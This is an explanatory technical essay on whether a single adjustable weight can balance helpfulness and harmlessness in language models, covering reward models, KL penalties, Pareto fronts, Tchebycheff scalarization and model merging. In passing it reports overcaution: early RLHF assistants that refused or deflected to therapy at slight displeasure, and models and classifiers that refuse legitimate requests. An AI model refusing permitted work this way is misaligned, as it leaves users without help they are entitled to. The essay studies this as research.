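# Can a single adjustable number capture the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in language models?

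## What is being traded, and what would one setting have to do?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Companies train it further to make an assistant, and two of the qualities they train for are helpfulness (doing what the user asks, and doing it well) and harmlessness (not producing text that hurts the user or anyone else). The two don't conflict on most requests, such as one for a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet formula, but when they do, the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. One way to leave that decision open is to provide a single setting, a number that an operator (a business that builds on the model) or a user can change to shift the balance.

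The terms "helpful" and "harmless" come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They described a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts, and takes care over sensitive advice. They expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict whenever a user wants help with something harmful. They also warned that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and with who is asking and where.

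### One request, three answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), illustrates the clash with a request for the electrical values needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The asker might run firework displays or might be building a bomb, and the wording does not show which. OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, answered in full and recommended components. It refused in one sentence when the researchers asked the same question slightly more bluntly. GPT-5, which had different safety training, withheld the numbers, pointed to the standards for professional displays and offered to draft a checklist for the equipment vendor.

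Full compliance helps the display technician most, but it is also the most dangerous answer to give a bomb-maker. The flat refusal is safe but helps neither of them. GPT-5's cautious answer gives the technician some help and the bomb-maker very little. Middle answers like this one are the main reason an adjustable balance is interesting. The right answer also depends on who is asking. In *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a scientist and a child who both ask how to make a potion. In their example, the scientist should get detailed steps and the child a protective reply.

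### How judgements become scores

Researchers still largely use the two objectives set out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For that paper, crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The instructions treated honesty as part of helpfulness, and it had no dataset of its own. Workers otherwise decided for themselves what helpfulness and harmlessness meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

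Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. If response A scores *d* points more than response B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), or about 73% for a one-point gap and 88% for a two-point gap. The scores therefore measure how reliably raters prefer an answer, not how much good or damage it does, so giving a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score equal weight does not express equal concern for the two.

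Bai and colleagues kept the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets separate but trained their assistant with a single reward model fitted to a mixture of both. They also varied the mixture in steps of 10%, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, systematically preferring the wrong answer, which is good evidence that the two kinds of data conflict. The conflict was weaker in larger models. Raising the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

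No response in that dataset carried both labels, because the two kinds of comparison came from different conversations. Later collections fixed this. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the same answers, and added 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Separate questions also seem easier to answer consistently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% when giving one overall preference. The labels still depend on the rules used to assign them. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-judged PKU-SafeRLHF answers under stricter rules about enabling harm, and some labels flipped, mainly where an answer gave harm-relevant facts in a neutral tone. Both datasets are still used as test beds, for example in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference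 Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026).

### Training on the scores

In this kind of training a language model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The training program draws responses from the policy, has the reward model score them, and shifts probability towards those that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find text that pleases the reward model without being any good, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts *x* and responses *y*, is

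reward(*x*, *y*) − β · log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting model, and β the price of departure. A response that the new policy makes ten times as likely as before costs 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it gives the penalty its name. Bai and colleagues set β at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

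Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a bare "I can't answer that" gets close to the best possible harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while helpfulness is hard. The red-teaming data made the problem worse. Because workers had always picked the more harmful response, the model could learn from the data what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The researchers report that adjusting the emphasis can produce models that are extremely avoidant on sensitive topics or models that almost always engage.

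So the balance was adjustable from the start, but each setting required a new training run. Some of the avoidance also came from how the researchers had gathered data, and a lopsided dataset can make the trade-off look steeper than it has to be. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI*, describes a relatively harmless assistant that does not evade questions, trained without any human labels for harm.

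### The front, and the number already in it

Suppose a developer has trained five policies and averaged each one's helpfulness and harmlessness scores over many prompts. The scores below are made up and use a scale from 0 to 10. The last four columns show *w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness, with the highest value in each column in bold.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 0.9 |
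|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses anything doubtful | 2 | 9 | **8.3** | 5.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| B: gives cautious answers | 6 | 8 | 7.8 | **7.0** | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| C: answers most things | 8 | 5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | **7.1** | 7.7 |
| D: answers nearly everything | 9 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 | **8.3** |
| E: refuses erratically | 5 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Policy E is dominated by policy B, which does at least as well on both objectives and better on at least one. Nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose E. The other four policies form the Pareto front of the set, which means that no policy in the set beats any of them on one objective without doing worse on the other. Which of the four is best depends on how one weighs the two objectives.

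The two weights form a preference vector, which has one non-negative weight per objective and sums to one. Adding up the objectives with those weights is called linear scalarization. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe it as the standard strategy in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) still defines its reward that way. In training, the weighted sum replaces the single reward in the formula above, and the KL penalty stays the same. The resulting front is specific to the starting model, the pair of reward models and the value of β used.

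With two objectives, Zhou and colleagues write the preference vector as [1 − *w*, *w*], so the single setting *w* determines both weights. In the table, raising *w* from 0 to 1 selects A at first, then B from 0.2, C from 0.6 and D from 0.75. One number is enough to identify any point on a two-objective front even without weights, because no two points share a helpfulness score. Three objectives would leave two free numbers, and *n* objectives would leave *n* − 1. What kind of number will actually lead a model to each point is a separate question.

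Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, instead of adding them, and their reward has no weight to adjust. Suppose a fully compliant answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a cautious one scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A sum with 0.7 of the weight on helpfulness ranks the compliant answer higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The product ranks the cautious answer higher, by 0.5 to 0, because no amount of helpfulness can offset a severe violation.

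To compare whole fronts, researchers often use the hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of score combinations that a set of results dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. From the point (0, 0), the table's front covers an area of 62. Without B, E would join the front and the area would be 53. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey, attributes the measure's popularity to its easy interpretation and good properties. The measure rewards both closeness to the true front and a good spread along it. But the choice of reference point can change which set scores higher. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set of results beats another by 44 to 40 from one reference point and loses by 48 to 49 from another. A small lead in hypervolume therefore means little by itself, and hypervolume does not show whether any particular balance is available.

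A better model or better data can also push the whole front outward, which no setting does. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) criticises earlier methods for only finding compromises along a fixed front. It reports an average gain of 4.6% in overall reward from rewriting training prompts to involve several objectives at once. In cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones, which looks like movement along the front. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 combines high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model, which looks like an outward shift.

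### Three tests for a single setting

A setting can work perfectly and still trade the wrong things if two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, don't describe what matters. Two policies with the same average scores may refuse quite different requests, such as medical questions in one case and chemistry questions in the other. The 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF are a reason to doubt that two scores are enough, though categories whose scores rise and fall together would not each need a separate number.

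*Can the setting reach every point of the front?* Lee and Cho (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe the field's goal as a policy that can provide any point of the Pareto front. A setting might fall short because a weighted sum skips any point that lies in a dent in the front, or because the trained model does not behave as the mathematics predicts. Lee and Cho focus on training, and find that some regions of preferences are harder than others and that existing methods under-train the harder ones.

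*Does the model move along the front in order as the setting changes?* Turning a setting towards helpfulness should make the model more helpful every time, and the model should lose no more harmlessness than necessary. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) moved its weights from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and the distributions of reward scores shifted in the matching direction. Individual answers often don't follow the setting, even when averages can. Tuan and colleagues tested individual cases by giving a model two requested scores, one for each quality, then raising one and checking whether the measured score rose too. Guessing would succeed about half the time, and writing the requested scores into the prompt of a small Llama 2 model did no better. After their preferred fine-tuning, the measured score rose in 73% of cases for safety and 65% for helpfulness.

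### Three things called a dial

Researchers and companies use "dial" or "knob" for numbers that act at different places, and evidence about one of these numbers does not apply to another.

A training weight, such as *w* above or the share of harmlessness data in Bai and colleagues' mixtures, takes effect during training. Each value produces a policy optimised for that balance, so the theory of Pareto fronts applies most directly to this kind of setting. In the simplest version, each value needs its own training run. A preference-conditioned model avoids this by taking the preference vector as an input, so its behaviour can be changed without retraining.

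An intervention strength is applied after training. In activation steering, an operator multiplies a chosen direction by a strength and adds it to the numbers that the model computes internally. Steering does not optimise the model for a balance, so the model may end up off the front. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the difficulty of choosing a strength: too little has no meaningful effect, and too much degrades the model's performance. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a strength to push the model's internal state towards a region it has learned to treat as safe. Stronger pushes generally make the model harder to trick into harmful answers, but can also make it refuse more harmless requests.

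A refusal threshold controls only when a model declines. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin every refusal with a special marker. The model refuses a request if the probability it assigns to that marker exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. Raising the threshold reduces refusals without retraining. They also gave five categories of refusal their own markers, which means setting five numbers instead of one. Companies face a similar choice with classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's exchanges. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers and accepted that they would block some benign uses. Adjusting this kind of threshold can replace the full pyrotechnics answer with a refusal, but it can't produce the cautious answer in between.

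## Can a weighted sum reach every good balance?

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several ways to turn rewards into one number. A weighted sum is the simplest, but it can miss a good balance no matter how the weights are set.

In the earlier table of five policies, each policy on the front had the highest weighted sum at some weight. That would no longer be true if policy B, the cautious one, scored 6 for harmlessness instead of 8. B would still be on the front, since A is less helpful and C is less harmless. But its weighted sum would be 6 at every weight, while the better of A and C always scores at least 6.2, so a developer who tried every value of *w* would never find B.

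### Why no weight selects the dent

The same thing can happen among the answers to a single request. For the question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, made-up scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness might be (0, 1) for a refusal, (1, 0) for full compliance and (0.4, 0.4) for a cautious answer. Neither of the other answers dominates the cautious one. With weight *w* on helpfulness and 1 − *w* on harmlessness, the refusal gets 1 − *w*, full compliance gets *w*, and the cautious answer gets 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the cautious answer never has the highest weighted sum.

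On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, each answer is a point. For a given *w*, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. Increasing the sum moves the line outwards without changing its slope. The answer with the highest sum is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards, so every other answer lies on or below the line. Mathematicians call this a supporting line, and a weighted sum can select a point only if the point has one.

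The cautious answer has no such line. If a line through (0.4, 0.4) had both the refusal and full compliance on or below it, the midpoint between those two answers, (0.5, 0.5), would also be on or below it. But the midpoint beats the cautious answer by 0.1 on both scores, so it lies above any such line.

Weighted sums find points in all parts of a front only if the front is convex. This rule was already well known when Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for it in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. When higher scores are better, convex means that the front bulges outwards or runs straight, with no dents. Das and Dennis also showed that evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced points, even on a convex front. If the front curves inwards all the way along, as it does with the three answers, a weighted sum finds only its two ends (Chen,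 Lin and colleagues, 2025, in the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*).

Rescaling the scores changes which weight leads to which point, but it doesn't make any new point reachable. Multiplying one score by ten, for example, only stretches the plot in one direction, so straight lines stay straight and any dents remain. Scale does affect how hard the weights are to set. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, warn that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small, and that a developer may then have to adjust the weights several times.

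### Minimising the worst shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarization uses the same kind of weights but combines the scores differently. It starts from an ideal point, which has the best possible score on every objective and which usually no policy attains. For each candidate it measures how far each score falls short of the ideal, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and keeps only the largest result. The best candidate is the one for which that number is smallest. With the ideal at (1, 1) and weight *v* on helpfulness, the quantity to minimise is

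max{ *v* · (1 − helpfulness), (1 − *v*) · (1 − harmlessness) }

The table compares the two rules on the three answers. The winning answer has the highest sum under one rule and the lowest shortfall under the other. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Answer | Sum, *w* = 0.3 | Sum, *w* = 0.5 | Sum, *w* = 0.7 | Shortfall, *v* = 0.3 | Shortfall, *v* = 0.5 | Shortfall, *v* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
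| Refusal (0, 1) | **0.70** | **0.50** | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Cautious (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | **0.30** | 0.42 |
| Compliance (1, 0) | 0.30 | **0.50** | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.50 | **0.30** |

The cautious answer wins for every *v* between 0.375 and 0.625. The refusal wins below that range and full compliance wins above it, so adjusting *v* can now select any of the three answers.

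This works for any front. If nothing dominates a point, we can choose *v* so that the point's two weighted shortfalls are equal. Another point with a smaller worst weighted shortfall would have to fall less short on both objectives, so it would dominate the chosen point, which is impossible. The argument needs care at the ends of the front, where a point may have no shortfall on one objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) handles this by placing the ideal slightly beyond the best achievable scores.

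The points with equal worst shortfall form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can fit into a dent where a straight line can't. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper, explains the difference this way. Both rules belong to a family, described in *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026), that raises each weighted shortfall to a power *p*, adds the results and takes the *p*-th root. Setting *p* to 1 gives the weighted sum, and letting it grow without limit gives the Tchebycheff rule. With equal weights, *p* = 2 is already enough to select the cautious answer, which then has a combined shortfall of 0.42, against 0.50 for each of the other two.

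Multiplying the scores, as Yuan and colleagues did for GPT-5, also favours the cautious answer, which gets 0.16 while both extreme answers get 0. The statistics paper also uses a product, with an adjustable power on one factor. That power is a poor single setting here, because any positive value leaves both extreme answers at 0 and the cautious answer always scores highest.

The Tchebycheff rule has drawbacks too. When policies tie, it can select one that another policy dominates. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action scores (0.8, 0.7) and another scores (0.8, 0.2). If nearly all the weight is on the first score, the two can tie, even though the first action dominates the second. If only one policy is optimal for a given set of weights, that policy is always on the front. Training is also harder, because the rule depends on the largest of several numbers. Abrupt changes occur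 when a different number becomes the largest, and the usual training methods rely on smooth changes. Chen and colleagues give a convergence rate at which halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many steps.

Smoothed versions of the rule replace the abrupt maximum with a gradual one. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, a smoothed version was the most robust method, judged by hypervolume, on highly non-convex fronts. This method needs an ideal point, which the researchers had to estimate during training. Developers of language models would face the same problem, because a reward model's scores have no natural ceiling.

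### What a coin flip does to the dent

So far each policy has given one fixed answer, but a language model can also refuse half the time and comply half the time. Its average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the cautious answer, as does any policy that complies with a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. If policies are judged by their average scores and can choose at random, the cautious answer is no longer on the front, so nothing is lost if maximizing a weighted sum never selects it.

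A policy's average score on a prompt is the sum, over all responses, of each response's probability times its score. Blending the probabilities of any two policies therefore blends their average scores in the same proportion, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. A set with this property is convex, and its front has no dents.

A language model, however, writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects what it can say next. Averaging two policies' token probabilities at every step would not give the same result as flipping a coin to choose one policy for the whole response. Mathematicians describe such sequences of choices with occupancy measures, which record how often, on average, a policy is in each situation and takes each action there. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text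 so far, and the action is the next token.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the argument for processes that run indefinitely. Each objective is a sum of occupancies times rewards, so blending two occupancy measures blends the objectives in the same proportion, as before. The possible occupancy measures are the lists of numbers in which no entry is negative, the entries sum to one, and the process enters each situation as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so a blend of two such lists also meets them. Dividing the occupancy of each situation-and-action pair by the occupancy of the situation turns the blended list back into a policy.

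For example, suppose one policy always begins "I can't" and another always begins "I suggest". An even blend always writes "I", then chooses "can't" or "suggest" with equal probability. After "can't", it continues as the first policy would, because the second never begins that way. A single model can therefore exactly reproduce the distribution of responses from choosing between the two policies by coin flip.

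Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the achievable average scores form a convex set when policies may choose at random. Every point on the front is therefore optimal for some set of weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular in shape, at least for policies that apply the same rule whenever the same situation arises, and this was a main reason for thinking weighted sums were inadequate.

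Qiu and colleagues extended the result to tasks with a fixed number of steps, which are closer to writing a response. They showed that the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. For stochastic policies, which may choose at random, weighted sums with positive weights find every policy on the front and no others. For deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation, weighted sums can miss some policies on the front. The Tchebycheff rule covers the front in both cases.

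The flat faces are a weakness because a point can be optimal for some weight without being the only optimal point. Li and colleagues explain that with two objectives, the front consists of straight segments that join neighbouring deterministic policies. The three-answer example has one segment, from refusal to compliance. At *w* = 0.5 the two extremes and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum, so the training program may return any of them. At 0.49 it returns pure refusal, and at 0.51 pure compliance.

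Lu and colleagues consider this a practical problem as well as a mathematical curiosity. Almost every weight leads to a deterministic policy, although almost every point on the front needs a stochastic one. The exact weights that allow a mixture are unknown in advance, and even a tiny error in them produces a deterministic policy at a corner of the front.

Applying the Tchebycheff rule to average scores gives the developer control over the mixtures. In this example, weight *v* selects the policy that complies with probability *v*, so a weight of 0.3 gives 30% compliance. But the rule no longer selects the cautious answer. At equal weights, the coin flip has a worst shortfall of 0.25, lower than the cautious answer's 0.30. The rule selects the cautious answer only if the developer applies it to each response separately, before averaging.

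### What training with a KL penalty selects

The KL penalty that developers normally add removes the ties. For one prompt, let R(*y*) be the weighted sum of scores for response *y*. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*y*) · [ R(*y*) − β log( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) ]

where π₀ is again the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp( R(*y*) / β ) / Z

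where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange to get R(*y*) = β log( π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) + β log Z. Putting that into the quantity above leaves β log Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so π\* is the one best policy.

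We can apply the formula to the three answers, using β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer a probability of one third. At equal weights, refusal and full compliance each have a weighted reward of 0.5, and the cautious answer has 0.4. Dividing by β gives 5, 5 and 4, whose exponentials are about 148, 148 and 55. The trained model refuses 42% of the time, complies fully 42% of the time and answers cautiously 16% of the time. Its average scores are about (0.48, 0.48), slightly worse than an even coin flip between refusal and full compliance.

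The cautious answer is most likely at *w* = 0.5. Moving *w* away from 0.5 raises the probability of one extreme answer by more than it lowers the other's. At *w* = 0.7, full compliance has a probability of 94% and the cautious answer has under 5%. A stronger penalty helps a little by keeping the model closer to where it began. With β = 1, the cautious answer's probability is 31%, but it can never exceed the one third it started with.

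The starting model matters more. Suppose it gave the cautious answer 90% of the time and each extreme 5%. The same training at equal weights would lower the cautious answer's share to 77%, and it would remain the most likely answer for any *w* between about 0.31 and 0.69. So training on a weighted sum can still produce cautious answers even if the sum gives them the lowest score, provided that earlier training has made them common and the penalty is strong enough to preserve them.

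Lu and colleagues use a similar term to remove ties. They add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For a single choice among answers with a uniform starting model, the bonus and the KL penalty differ only by a constant. The bonus rounds off the flat faces of the achievable set, so that each weight gives one point on the new front and a small change in weight gives a small change in the result. It also somewhat distorts the original problem. They tested bonus strengths from 0.02 to 0.8 on a simulated hopping robot. Larger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance was worse.

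### Models that always give the same answer

The coin flip is available only if the model is allowed to choose at random. A developer can instead have the model always return its most probable response, perhaps so that the same question gets the same answer. In the example with the uniform start, the model then gives an extreme answer at every weight, with the two extremes tied at *w* = 0.5. The dent therefore returns, and the weighted sum cannot reach the balances inside it.

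One good reason to prefer consistency is that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners, as Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the introductory notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The notes give an example from healthcare, where two patients in the same condition could receive different treatments by chance. A company would be in a similar position if it had to explain why its assistant gave one customer explosives data and refused the next.

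Averaging over many prompts makes the dent much shallower, however. With 1,000 equally common prompts, each with the same three possible answers, a deterministic policy that complies with 500 and refuses the other 500 also averages (0.5, 0.5). Real prompts differ, and a policy that maximizes a weighted sum would tend to comply where compliance gains a lot of helpfulness for little harm and refuse elsewhere, which is more sensible than a coin flip. A front plotted from averages over a large test set may therefore look smooth even when each prompt gets an extreme answer.

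### Models with too little capacity

The convexity proofs also assume that a policy can assign any probabilities in every situation. A neural network has a limited number of adjustable parameters, so it may be unable to represent some blends of two policies. In convex problems, each point on the front can be reached with some set of weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) asked whether the same is true of neural networks, whose training problems are not convex.

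Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, showed that a weighted sum can miss good balances in two-layer linear networks, where several prediction tasks share one hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for the units. For the narrowest and widest of these smaller layers, the achievable scores form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in the valley where the surfaces meet, which no weighted sum can reach.

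They tested this on data from a robot arm, using a network with one hidden unit to predict three of the arm's torques. They trained 100,000 predictors, each with a random weighting of the three tasks. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, favouring one or two tasks, and left much of the centre empty. Two methods that adjust the balance between tasks during training found solutions in the centre.

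This is good evidence that limited capacity can produce dents, but weak evidence about a trade-off between two objectives. For a network with one hidden unit, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole front if one can flip the signs of the tasks' best predictors so that no two of them are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, because flipping one sign turns a negative correlation positive. It may not be possible with three, because each flip changes the sign of two of the three correlations, so if all three start negative, at least one will always be negative. The failure they prove therefore requires at least three tasks. Their proofs also cover only linear networks, which are far simpler than language models. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat the specialised methods.

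Their remedy is again to choose at random between two trained networks, using the first with some fixed probability and the second otherwise. Each average loss is then the two networks' losses weighted by those probabilities, which makes the front convex. For language models, this would mean storing and running two large models.

### A coin flip is not a cautious answer

The remaining assumption, that only average scores matter, is hard to defend here. Under the coin flip, half of the display technicians who ask about the pyrotechnic charge get a useless refusal and half of the bomb-makers get complete instructions. The cautious policy avoids both outcomes. A bomb-maker can also ask repeatedly, and if each attempt is a fresh coin flip, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 97% of the time.

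The disagreement is about whether to average each score over the responses and then judge the pair of averages, or to judge each response as a whole and then average the judgements. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) study the second approach, which maximises the expected scalarized return, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it does for most other rules. For example, if the rule multiplies helpfulness by harmlessness, the coin flip judged on its averages gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and beats the cautious answer's 0.16. If each response is judged separately, the coin flip gets 0 whichever way it lands, and the cautious answer still gets 0.16.

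Luo and Pappas show that with two objectives, if value depends only on the average scores and rises with both, some mixture of at most two deterministic policies is optimal, however complicated the rule for combining the averages. A developer who cares only about averages therefore never needs the cautious answer in the three-answer example, but one who cares about individual responses may want only that answer.

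Judging each response separately is often awkward when rewards arrive over many steps, because the program has to keep track of the rewards collected so far. It is easier for language models when the reward model scores only the finished response, since the developer can combine the two scores with any formula and use the result as an ordinary reward. In the example with the uniform start and β = 0.1, let each response's reward be minus its largest weighted shortfall. At equal weights, the formula for π\* then gives the cautious answer a probability of 79%, compared with 16% under the weighted sum.

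Another way is to change the scores before adding them. Taking the square root of each score leaves the refusal and full compliance unchanged but raises the cautious answer to about (0.63, 0.63). The cautious answer then beats the coin flip on both scores, and a weighted sum selects it at equal weights. Whether there is a dent thus depends partly on the units. Square roots preserve the order of answers on each score, and therefore which answers dominate which, but they change how a middling answer compares with a gamble between extremes. Reward-model scores measure only how reliably raters prefer an answer, so there is no particular reason to expect their averages to rank such gambles correctly.

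### A different number instead of a second one

With two objectives, a dent in the trade-off curve is a reason to change what the setting controls, for example from ordinary weights to Tchebycheff weights. Tchebycheff weights also sum to one, so there is still only one number to set. Adding a second number to a weighted sum would not help, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking.

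The developer can also set a minimum harmlessness score and take the most helpful answer that meets it. In the example, a minimum of 0 selects full compliance, a minimum above 0 and up to 0.4 selects the cautious answer, and a higher one selects the refusal. This method reaches every point on any two-objective front, because if the minimum equals a point's harmlessness score, a more helpful answer that met it would dominate the point.

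How much the choice of rule matters depends on the front. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which used Tchebycheff weights to improve the software around AI agents, notes that the rule's advantage matters only if the objectives conflict. In one of its searches, a single design was best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off. If the front does have a dent, it also matters whether the developer applies the new rule to the average or to each response. A minimum of 0.4 on average harmlessness would still permit a model that complies fully with 60% of dangerous requests and refuses the rest, while the same minimum on every response would rule out full compliance.

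## Can separately trained models be combined to give the balances in between?

Even with a formula for the best policy at a given weight, someone still has to train that policy. Each setting from 0 to 1 calls for a different policy, and developers can't train them all. Several research groups therefore train one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and combine the two once someone has chosen a setting. In the formulas that follow, *w* is the weight on helpfulness, and subscript 0 marks the starting model, 1 the helpfulness model and 2 the harmlessness model.

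### One training run per weight

The most direct method is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer picks a weight, trains a model on the KL-penalised weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, and repeats this for each weight. Because each model is trained for the exact balance it will serve, researchers use the resulting front as the benchmark for methods that need less training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in preference can change the best solution a lot, so a developer has to train and keep a model for each of many closely spaced weights.

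Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, also needs one run per weight but makes each run cheaper. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers that raters have compared, without any reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy π\*, which says that the weighted reward of an answer *y* equals β · L(*y*) + β log Z. Here L(*y*) is log( π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ), the change in the answer's log-probability since training began. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, subtracting one equation from the other removes log Z, which is a sum over all possible answers and too large to compute. Solving for helpfulness then gives

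R₁(A) − R₁(B) = (β/*w*) · [L(A) − L(B)] − ((1 − *w*)/*w*) · [R₂(A) − R₂(B)]

The right-hand side contains only the language model's probabilities and the scores of a harmlessness reward model, which the developer trains once and reuses for every weight. If *g* is the value of that side and raters found A more helpful, the loss for the pair is

−log( 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)) )

The loss is therefore small when the model's probabilities imply the helpfulness gap that the raters saw. When *w* = 1, the harmlessness term disappears and the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

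Suppose *w* is 0.5, and A is one point more helpful than B but two points less harmless. The right-hand side equals the true gap of 1 only if β · [L(A) − L(B)] is −0.5, which is also the gap in weighted reward (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2). So the model learns to favour B, even though A won the comparison it trains on.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO at six weights from 0 to 1 on 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They relabelled the data with two existing reward models and scored the results with the same two, so that the standard was known. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF under both a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a stronger one (β = 0.5). RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusals score well and are easy to find through reinforcement learning. Training one model took 4.0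 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. Covering eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would therefore take about 44 GPU hours with MODPO or 152 with RLHF, and these models were small even for 2023.

### Averaging the parameters

Rame and colleagues proposed a much cheaper method in the same year. They train one model per reward, both from the same starting model, and then average the parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) one by one:

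θ(*w*) = *w* · θ₁ + (1 − *w*) · θ₂

where θ stands for the full list of parameters. Two training runs then cover every setting, and the merged model costs no more to run than either original. They call it a rewarded soup.

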